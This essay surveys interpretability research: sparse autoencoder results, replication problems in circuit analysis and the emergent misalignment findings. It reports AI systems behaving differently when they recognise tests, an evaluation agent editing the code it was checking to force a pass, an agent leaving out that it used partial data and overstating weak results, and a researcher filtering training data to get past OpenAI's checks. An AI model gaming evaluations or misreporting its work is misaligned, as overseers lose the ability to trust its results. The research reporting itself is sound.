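Suppose a layer has two neurons. A picture of a cat gives them activations of 4 and 3, and a picture of a car gives 3 and 4, so each neuron responds to both. An SAE could treat each neuron as a feature, and its code for the cat would be (4, 3). It could also learn the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The cat is then 5 × (0.8, 0.6), which has the code (5, 0), and the car has the code (0, 5). Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty for the cat is 0.7 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Training therefore favours the second, where each feature has one meaning. It even favours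 a small error that saves on the penalty. If the cat feature has strength z, the loss is (5 − z)² + 0.1z, which is lowest at z = 4.95. (Developers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could escape the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.)

The training loss does not measure whether a feature is meaningful, so after training, researchers read the texts that activate each feature, or ask a language model to describe those texts, and hope that one description fits.

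### A recipe that newcomers could follow

The method suited newcomers to the field. They could follow a fixed recipe and check within one training run whether a change had helped by looking at two numbers, the reconstruction error and the sparsity. Training SAEs for every layer of a large model is expensive, but Google DeepMind and others published theirs, including some with about a million features for a single layer. The website Neuronpedia let anybody type in a sentence and see which features activated.

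Researchers could also vary many parts of the method. One version, TopK, drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the k strongest features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024, two of them on the same day.

Nobody seems to have counted the papers on SAEs or the people working on them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same study, called SAEs the hot topic of interpretability for the past year and a half. At one point, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study the basic science of SAEs. *Reverse engineering*, a page from an online survey of technical safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 FTEs work on reverse-engineering neural networks, but that estimate covers many methods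 besides SAEs.

### Do SAEs help with anything?

Researchers don't have a list of a model's true concepts, so they can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. Most papers compared SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity instead. Kantamneni and colleagues thought a real advance in understanding should also improve performance on some practical task, and they chose probing as that task. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property of a text from a model's activations, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page.

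They collected 113 such tasks and used the language model Gemma 2 9B. Ordinary probes received the activations of one layer at the end of the text. SAE probes received only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between positive and negative examples. If those features matched real concepts, the SAE probes should have been less likely to pick up irrelevant patterns.

A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score can make SAEs look better than they are. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method for each task by its performance on validation data, then evaluated it on fresh test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With SAE probes included, this procedure selected one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without them.

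This comparison used plenty of clean data, where any reasonable method works. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5% of the data, and flipping up to half of the labels at random. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance on average in any of these conditions.

They also changed the test texts on eight tasks, and SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes. Given a random English text containing the phrase "living room" and a random one without it, one feature ranked them correctly 99% of the time. On French translations the figure was 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The feature responded mainly to the English words, although it had looked like the concept of a living room.

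Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how a weak comparison can produce such a result. When both kinds of probe used only the end of the text, SAE probes beat ordinary ones on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use the whole text, they won on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use it too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results in other parts of the project also kept disappearing once they had tried hard to find a strong alternative.

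The study also found that, across the eight architectures, later versions did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. More than a year of work on variants had improved the metrics researchers were optimising without a clear gain on this task.

Probing is only one use of SAEs, and even a perfect list of a model's concepts might help a probe only a little. Another use is steering, which means changing a model's activations to move its answers towards some concept. In *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, simple methods also outperformed SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut that result, finding that SAEs came close to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model through a small set of extra weights, if researchers used labelled data to choose and name the features. The SAEs evidently contained useful features that the benchmark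 had not made the best use of. But anyone with labelled data can also fine-tune the model directly, so this finding makes SAEs look competitive for steering but not necessary.

Other tests concern the features themselves. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Kantamneni and colleagues, found that SAEs can find understandable features in language models whose weights are random. Such a model has learned nothing, so those features must come from the text or the SAE. Finding understandable features in a trained model is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on data constructed from known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Real networks may be easier or harder than this artificial case, but the result shows that SAE training can miss most features even when they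 certainly exist.

### Google DeepMind changes direction

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published their own test. They wanted to detect users asking for something harmful, even when the request contained a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's refusals). They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks. Some prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capitals, so a probe could not succeed by spotting alarming words.

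An ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, but about 20 together could. Those 20 also worked on similar prompts but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap.

The team then gave an ordinary probe the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the real activations x. This probe also did worse on the new prompts, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent, and that no choice of SAE features could have recovered it.

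Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this test and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent. Between them, they had also helped create at least four of the eight architectures, which makes them unlikely critics. Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in it, but they still saw some use for SAEs. For instance, they had learned from SAE features that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets. An ordinary probe might have relied on these differences without anybody noticing.

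In December 2025, the team explained a wider change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and it argued that researchers should start from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI. They should then find a proxy task, a problem on today's models that lets them measure progress toward that goal, and try the simplest methods first. Projects can also begin from curiosity, but after about two weeks the researchers should look for a task that could prove their insight wrong.

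Google DeepMind's team takes its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations that represented this awareness. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. (The direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, which would inflate the 8%, though Google DeepMind's team doubts it.) SAEs did no better, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for this kind of use.

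Google DeepMind's team also admits that in the first six months after SAEs took off, it learned little about whether they could give an understandable description of any activation, which was the reason for working on them. It had lowered the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team thinks it would have progressed much faster if it had measured success on tasks from the start. Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write that they are about to lie, which could get a perfect score and still miss real deception.

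In an appendix, the team considers whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded and finds it "pretty hard to tell". Its impression is that most interpretability researchers do science out of curiosity, partly because they enjoy it, but it can't say how many are trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It is more confident in saying that the next researcher to join would probably achieve more on practical tasks. The team calls this practical work the most neglected and tractable part of interpretability and asks people to join. Nanda, a co-author, said much the same about circuits and neurons in 2022, and he still sees a shortage of people, but for different problems.

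Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. The team also spends more time investigating why a model misbehaved. These would be reasons to want practical results sooner even if the older agenda had been going well.

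### The case for full understanding

Four days after Google DeepMind's essay, a researcher at OpenAI published a reply of sorts, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The researcher compares practical methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, which yields scattered clues and can suggest a false explanation. He or she compares full understanding to using a proper debugger, which quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. The researcher also argues that knowing why a safety method works makes it more likely to survive a change in how developers build AI, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

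This researcher agrees with Google DeepMind's team that a field needs feedback, but thinks ambitious work already has it. One test is to replace everything outside a supposed circuit with average values and see whether the model still performs the behaviour. There has been progress by this standard. The 2022 circuit for predicting "Mary" after "John and Mary" contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 in total. OpenAI's researchers can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But they train special models with very few connections to make this possible, and nobody has yet done the same for an ordinary model. The researcher concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests.

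One commenter questioned the goal itself, arguing that a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold, and that even answering one narrow question requires some assurance that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue. Another commenter saw a limit to practical methods. If developers use a warning signal to train or select models, they may end up with models that still have the problem but no longer trigger the signal. A fuller understanding might let them fix the cause instead. This commenter thought a direction could be promising if it might produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. Google DeepMind's team wants work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five, so part of the disagreement is about how much time remains.

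A comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises an older objection to choosing research by its expected use, which is that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change, especially before they had developed them. Google DeepMind's team accepts that some of the field should do research without a predicted use, but doubts that there is too little of it.

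SAEs have defenders, whose best argument is that the tests covered probing and steering, where the researcher already knows the concept and usually has examples of it. An SAE needs no examples, so it should be most useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Google DeepMind's team accepts this and calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovery. Researchers have used them to extract a hidden goal from a model and to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) include a new SAE variant from its fellows, so newcomers were still extending the method then.

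By then SAEs had competition in discovery too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also compresses and rebuilds activations, but uses ordinary text instead of a list of features. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not write this in its output. AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model also did better with the tool than without it. Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the critical study of SAEs, was one of the three lead authors.

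Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, poses a more radical challenge, proposing as a working hypothesis that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. The image model with the cat and car neuron had almost no understandable neurons in its last layer. In a model with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in language models too, without training a second network to untangle them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) finds this work well thought through but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished architectures.

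In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons on practical tasks as part of Anthropic's fellowship. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If these results hold up, many SAE researchers were solving a smaller problem than they thought. The entries about single neurons in Nanda's 2022 list would also look more promising than in 2024, when SAEs seemed to have made them obsolete.

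### Searching under the streetlight

John Wentworth, a theoretical alignment researcher, offered a general explanation for misplaced effort in December 2024, before most of the negative results. His essay *The Field of AI Alignment* begins with the joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth believes that most alignment researchers similarly work on problems they can solve and avoid the ones that will decide whether humanity survives.

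He explains this partly by selection. Suppose two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a place at MATS or a small grant. Alice spends a few months on how to make an AI system reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. She learns why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work has made humanity safer. After enough rounds of this, most of the people left in the field are working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

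Wentworth also thinks individual newcomers notice the hard part of a problem, see no way to begin, and turn to an easier version, which they justify afterwards. He blames recruitment from university clubs and would prefer people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, because they can borrow tools from other subjects. If he is right, more newcomers of the usual kind would add very little, and better mentors could not make up for years of missing study.

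The discussion under *The Field of AI Alignment* contains strong replies. One commenter, writing from the perspective of MATS, corrects the post's description of recruits. Only about 20% of fellows in the last four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and about half of those MATS accepts are working professionals. Another commenter points out that theorists disagree about what the hard parts are, so most of them must be wrong. A researcher who refuses to leave a supposedly central problem may therefore waste as many years as one who picks an easy problem. A third compares alignment with the history of language models. Many experts dismissed early models like GPT-2 as shallow imitation that made no progress on real intelligence, but that was the line of work that succeeded, so it is hard to judge from the outside which easy problems will lead to progress.

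Wentworth answered that every field has bad work and that his complaint was about which work becomes popular. He largely exempted interpretability from this complaint. He thought most interpretability work was poor, but that the popular work was not too badly chosen, and that with about ten times as much time the field might plausibly handle the core problems. He wrote this when SAEs were at the height of their popularity.

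Some of what happened with SAEs fits his argument better than it fits his exemption. Reconstruction error was a streetlight. Anyone could lower it and publish the result, but a lower error was little evidence that the features were real. A new architecture gave a newcomer the kind of tangible output that keeps Bob in the field, whereas a careful test could easily have ended with nothing to show. Smith and colleagues didn't consider their results a good fit for a paper.

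But the original bet was reasonable. An understandable description of any activation would have helped with almost everything else in interpretability, including the hard problem of telling what a model is really thinking. Nobody could have known in 2023 that simple probes would be so hard to beat. And unlike Bob in Wentworth's story, who never stops, several of the people with the most invested in SAEs designed tests that the method could fail, published the failures and moved on. Only about 16 months passed between the first of the eight architectures and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which is quick for a science.

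The correction could still have come sooner and with less work. If 50 people worked full time on SAEs during those 16 months, which is only a guess, they spent about 67 person-years. If the probing study took its five authors half a year each, it used 2.5 person-years, or less than 4% of that total. Its version of the test needed the large sets of SAEs that Google DeepMind and others published in 2024, so some of the earlier work was necessary. But a smaller test, with fewer than eight architectures and only a few datasets, would have been possible earlier.

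Another researcher joining in 2024 would probably have added little by building a ninth architecture, but could have redirected dozens of people by asking whether the first eight were useful. Too few people were asking that question, which had more to do with taste and incentives than with the number of researchers. Junior researchers could take it on too. Kantamneni and Joshua Engels led the probing study as newcomers in Nanda's group at MATS, and Engels devised its main safeguard against overstating how well SAEs performed. Nanda provided the direction and had the standing to publish negative results about a method he had helped to build.

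## Do interpretability findings replicate?

Interpretability papers count as progress only if their findings hold up when somebody else checks them. The easiest check, called reproduction, is to rerun the original code on the original data. This often works when the authors have shared their code, but it repeats any mistakes in that code.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an AI agent studied how a language model completes acronyms and reported a score of 0.66 for its explanation. The agent's script used only the first 20 examples, but the agent didn't mention this in its report. Rerunning the script would have given 0.66 again. When another agent followed the written instructions and used all the examples, it got 0.72. Although the new score was higher, the original score was not the result of the experiment described in the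 report.

Replication is a stronger test, in which the tester rebuilds the experiment or changes something that shouldn't matter if the claim is true.

| What the tester changes | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|
| Implementation | The code had a bug, or the paper left out a step |
| Random seed | The finding was an accident of training or sampling |
| Dataset | The finding was about those particular examples |
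| Model | The finding was about one network, not networks in general |
| Measure of success | The finding depends on how the researchers kept score |

How much a failure to replicate matters depends on the claim. A description of GPT-2 Small can be correct even if no other model works the same way, but most researchers study GPT-2 Small to learn about other models.

### Scoring the "John and Mary" circuit

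*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to predict "Mary" after a sentence about John and Mary, which the paper describes as the most studied circuit in any language model. It tests how much the circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers measure it.

The original researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with names. For each sentence, the model gives every possible next word a number called a logit, and the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" shows how strongly it prefers the right answer. The researchers then switched off the attention heads outside the circuit and measured how much of the gap was left:

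score = (gap with the circuit alone ÷ gap in the full model) × 100%

They got 87%. If the full model's gap were 3, the circuit alone would produce a gap of about 2.6.

Switching off a head means replacing its output, and the analyst has to choose the replacement. Using zeros removes everything the head contributes, which may include the information that the next word should be a name. The original researchers instead used the head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names, such as one where Gary and Nora go to the store and Naomi buys flowers. This average keeps whatever the sentences have in common, so the circuit only has to determine *which* name comes next. Both methods are reasonable, but they test different abilities.

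The analyst also chooses whether to replace a head's whole output or only what it sends along particular connections. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second method. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median well above 100%, so the circuit gave "Mary" a larger advantage than the full model did. Scores fell when they replaced outputs at every word instead of only at the words the hypothesis specified.

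Even the order of averaging and dividing can affect the score. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 2.5/2.5 = 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2 = 137.5%. The original researchers divided the averages, which also gave the lower score on the real data.

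The circuit imitates the model well on average but poorly on many individual sentences. With the method held fixed, scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

This doesn't make the circuit false, but the 87% depends on the test as well as the circuit, so it isn't comparable with a score from a different test. Miller and colleagues looked at seven earlier studies of how models produce particular behaviours and found that no two used the same procedure.

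Matching the procedures can make a disagreement disappear. Researchers can build tiny networks by translating a program directly into weights, so they know the correct circuit in advance. An earlier study used two such networks to test three automatic methods of finding circuits, and none fully recovered the correct circuit. But that study defined the correct circuit by replacing outputs with zeros, while the methods replaced them with outputs from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both and had all three methods look for connections, every method found the circuit perfectly.

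### When analysts make different choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices at once on the same task: the search method, the way of switching off components, the replacement sentences, the measure of success, the circuit-size cut-off, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running it. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

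A computer program then turned each circuit into a brief statement of the kind that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. It gave the part of the network that did most of the work (early, middle or late layers) and the size of the circuit. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that a large circuit in the early layers was responsible. The next, from 28.5%, was that a small circuit in the late layers was responsible. Nine different statements appeared in all, and the chance that two randomly chosen combinations disagree is one minus the sum of the squared shares:

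1 − (0.411² + 0.285² + … ) ≈ 0.73

The circuits themselves had little in common. In the median pair, 4% of the connections found in either circuit appeared in both.

The figure of 73% probably overstates how often real analysts would disagree. It gives every combination the same weight, although experts would avoid some of them, and it compares circuits of 10 connections with circuits of 10,000. More than half of the circuits came from one of the four measures of success, because usually no circuit met the cut-off on the other three. Even if all analysts used the same measure, they would still disagree 59% of the time. The fairest comparison is between circuits of the same size, judged only by which layers they point to. Disagreement then falls to 27%, compared with 38% for circuits drawn at random. The search methods evidently find something real, but two competent people could still give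 a regulator contradictory accounts of one small model. Mahale tested no other model or task.

Random seeds, which here decided only which sentences the analyst sampled, made almost no difference on top of the other choices, but the choice of sentences can still matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that a connection's importance varies from one input to the next, even when researchers calculate it exactly. Researchers then average over a limited set of inputs and keep the connections above a cut-off, so a tiny difference in importance can decide whether a connection is included in the circuit. However, the study counts all connections equally and notes that a stable core might exist among the most important ones.

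One remedy is to keep only the parts of a circuit that survive changes to the data. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs a search method many times, each time on a random part of the dataset, and keeps the components that nearly always appear. Suppose each run deletes each example with probability 0.9, and a component must appear in more than 95% of runs. If five examples change, about 59% of the runs (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) include none of them and give the same result as before. Because of this overlap, the method can guarantee, at a chosen level of confidence, that up to five changes won't alter the decision about that component. On GPT-2 Small, the resulting circuits used up to 80% fewer connections and were at least as accurate. The guarantee covers changes to the dataset but not to the other choices that Mahale varied.

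### More than one right answer

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same method. For example, a network might compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. It might compute "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", then output 1 when only the first is true. Or it might compute "only A is 1" and "only B is 1", then output 1 when either is true. Both procedures give the right answer for all four pairs of inputs, so a researcher has to look inside the network to tell them apart.

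Examining a network's internals may not identify a single explanation of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers also tried the reverse approach, starting from each of two algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like its steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

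Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, which offers some hope for language models, since they use the same neurons for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues studied only small networks and admit that the problem may not carry over to language models, but they think the burden of proof is on anyone who claims it doesn't.

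An engineer who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour can use any explanation that makes correct predictions. But someone who wants to know whether a model really intends to deceive its users needs evidence that rules out other explanations.

Interpretability methods can also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity related to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. In the interpretability version, a probe on a language model with random weights could still tell, to some extent, whether a film review was positive. Even a random network passes on information about the words it receives, so a successful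 probe doesn't show that training taught the model anything about sentiment.

The obvious safeguard is to run the same analysis on randomised networks. If the trained network scores higher than all 20 random ones, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, just under the usual 5% limit. Some versions of the test need no more compute than a single run of the model. The test shows whether a method has detected something the network learned, but it doesn't help choose between 85 circuits that all work.

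Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn partly different features, so a feature that appears in one training run may not appear in the next. A feature that does reappear is better evidence that the network learned it, but still not enough, because SAEs also find interpretable features in networks with random weights.

### Findings that have held up

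Some simple mechanisms recur across models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that attend to the word (or piece of a word) just before the current one. Trott examined models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with each size trained using nine different random seeds. In all of them, these heads tended to appear after about a thousand training steps, and a single curve over training time accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the heads attended to the previous word. The larger models developed them earlier.

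The heads' positions in the network were much less consistent, so a claim like "models develop a previous-word head early in training" replicates, but "the head is in layer 3" may not. Trott measured only where the heads directed their attention, which doesn't prove that the model uses them in the expected way. Other researchers have found a related kind, induction heads, in models of many sizes. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Both kinds do something simple that helps predict the next word, so it makes sense that different models learn them. More specialised circuits may replicate less reliably.

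A finding can also hold up only in part. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes a dispute about how small networks learn group operations, a family of calculations that includes modular addition. Two peer-reviewed papers, one co-written by Nanda, gave contradictory explanations. A third paper later showed that both explanations were partly correct, and that different methods had made the two impossible to compare. Counting each of the first two papers as a solved problem would have overstated progress.

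These cases don't establish a failure rate for the field. The most detailed criticism concerns one circuit in one small model from 2019, which the critics chose because it was famous and easy to study. Estimating that rate would require replicating a random sample of papers.

### Checking the code as well as the paper

A reviewer who reads only the paper would miss many of these problems. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that also examines the code and data. It checks whether the conclusions match the results, then runs the code. An agent that hasn't seen the report repeats the experiments from the plan and the code, and another agent compares its results with the originals. The system also tests whether the finding holds for a new model or new examples, making up to three attempts to find suitable ones.

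Each answer is a simple pass or fail, and the system passes an item only if it does so in three separate runs. Bai and colleagues tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research, ten of each kind:

| Research | Items passed | Agreement with a human judge | Human time per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published projects with human-written code | 78.9% | 80.5% | 3.35 hours |
| Known results that an AI agent tried to replicate | 75.0% | 86.4% | 1.0 hour |
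| Open questions that an AI agent studied | 75.7% | 80.5% | 2.3 hours |

Some of the human-written projects had missing or broken files. One project on removing concepts from a model lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper, and another included a notebook that wouldn't open. A missing file prevents others from checking a result, but the result may still be correct. Six of the ten projects gave proper measures of uncertainty for their main results. All the failures to generalise were in the human-written projects, partly because their code was often tailored to particular models.

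The agent-written projects had more worrying problems with their conclusions. None of the 20 gave proper measures of uncertainty. In one, the agent tried to rediscover the "John and Mary" circuit. The circuit it found recovered −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, which means it slightly favoured the wrong one. The agent still concluded that the results strongly supported its hypothesis. The agent may have remembered the published answer from its training data.

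Human judges found 87 problems across the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the judges had missed, most of them in running the code or generalising the results. When it couldn't run the code, or could read only the report, its agreement with the judges fell to about 45%.

The human judges were three of the researchers who built the system, and only one of them examined each project, so 80% agreement is a weaker result than it would be with independent judges. The judges and the system often disagreed about whether repeated code was redundant, which has little to do with whether a finding is true. In early trials, the system sometimes edited the code it was checking to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files. The system took about an hour to check a human-written project, roughly a third of the time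 a person needed, so it could make routine checks much faster. But the judges caught 20 problems that it missed, many of which required a broader view of what the research was supposed to show.

### Who does the checking, and why so few

Researchers who produce interpretability findings also do much of the checking. Bilal Chughtai, for example, helped test the scores for the "John and Mary" circuit and was the lead author of one of the two conflicting papers on group operations. These researchers know where the weak points are, but they have their own research to do. Rebuilding an experiment takes much longer than rerunning its code and usually earns little credit. Miller and colleagues, though, got a fast public software library from the work as well as a paper.

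According to Lan and colleagues, researchers advance their careers by publishing new findings, while replicating and correcting earlier work brings little prestige. Much of what people learn about flaws stays in forum comments, chat servers and private messages. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and small corrections, get credit for them, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. Tools would trace each claim back to the evidence it depends on, so that readers could see what else is in doubt when an experiment fails. The proposal needs many participants, whom Lan and colleagues acknowledge they haven't yet recruited. The platform would make credit more visible, but that would help researchers' careers only if employers valued it.

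The work itself may not be very expensive. zroe1, a user of the forum LessWrong, reported difficulty replicating several well-received AI safety papers, and estimated that a junior researcher could find out how solid a paper was in 10 to 25 hours. On this estimate, checking all 657 interpretability papers that the three big machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026 would take

657 × 10 = 6,570 to 657 × 25 = 16,425 hours,

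or about four to nine people working for a year. Many papers would take longer, particularly if they involve large models or if the authors haven't shared their code. But even three times as much work would be small for a field with hundreds of researchers, and most papers don't need checking because nobody builds on them.

Some money is available too. zroe1 thought that about $200,000 a year would pay for a small team to check most of the important safety papers, and one commenter expected to give at least $100,000 to an organisation that did this. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, has made grants, typically of a few hundred dollars, to cover computing costs for people who replicate safety research or run their own tests. Second Look Research, which replicates AI safety papers, ran a fellowship for this work in summer 2026.

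Replication therefore fits the claim that young alignment subfields are short of researchers quite well. It is useful, somebody else has already chosen the problem, and a newcomer can do much of it. One of the beginner problems on Nanda's 2022 list was a replication that checked whether other models contain the "John and Mary" circuit. Unreliable findings also leave more for newcomers to do, because some problems that look solved are still open.

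Beginners can't do all of the replication work alone, though. zroe1 didn't name the papers that failed to replicate, so nobody else could check whether the papers or the replication attempts were at fault. Commenters suggested asking the original authors whether some important detail was missing, since a result can be genuine but hard to reproduce. Someone experienced has to judge why a replication failed and decide which papers matter enough to check. This takes less of a mentor's time than supervising a new project, because the original paper supplies the question and the method.

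Hundreds of researchers already have the skills to replicate interpretability findings, but they write new papers instead because employers and conferences reward those. A shortage of people therefore doesn't explain why so much replication remains undone. If more researchers join under the same incentives, most will presumably also write new papers, and the number of unchecked findings will grow. Paying a few people specifically to replicate the most influential results would probably do more for the field's reliability than adding the same number of ordinary recruits.

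## Emergent misalignment: what one surprising result set off

Researchers quickly replicate a result that surprises them enough. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, reported that training a chatbot to write insecure code also led it to praise Nazis and suggest poisoning a husband. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Outsiders had rebuilt the model within a month, and dozens of follow-ups have appeared since. The sudden change was the arrival of an attractive problem rather than of new researchers, so the response shows how many existing researchers were ready to switch topics.

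### The experiment and its controls

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how the team fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for simple code and received code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The team then asked the model neutral questions, such as what it would wish for. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

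The lower figure is fairer. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team fixed the larger set of 48 questions in advance, but picked the eight behind the 20% afterwards because they had produced interesting behaviour.

Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk by Truthful AI's director Owain Evans, goes through the comparisons that narrow down the cause:

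| Training data for GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to neutral questions | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code the user didn't ask for | Yes | – |
| Secure code | Almost none | Any fine-tuning on code has this effect |
| Insecure code the user asked for, with a reason | Almost none | Insecure code has this effect whatever the context |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | Almost none | The model has simply lost its safety training |

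The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, unlike a jailbroken model. Its misalignment seems to depend on the training examples showing an assistant quietly harming a user who trusts it.

### A chance discovery

Betley's account, *Finding emergent misalignment*, describes how he came across the result while trying to learn whether a model trained to write insecure code could tell that it was doing so. OpenAI's automatic checks had rejected the training file, and the experiment was a low priority. He tried again while strengthening a finished paper. He deleted suspicious examples, had GPT-4o rate how suspicious the rest looked, and searched for the cut-off that kept as many as possible while still passing the checks.

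He then asked the new model how aligned it was with human values, though he can't recall why. It rated itself much lower than the original model did. His wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking for a napalm recipe. The model refused, but when they asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it eventually gave a clearly misaligned answer.

Betley thinks they were very lucky. With 2,000 examples instead of 6,000 the effect is very weak, so a slightly stricter check by OpenAI might have hidden it. The published wording of the "three thoughts" question gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one in n attempts is

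1 − 0.95ⁿ,

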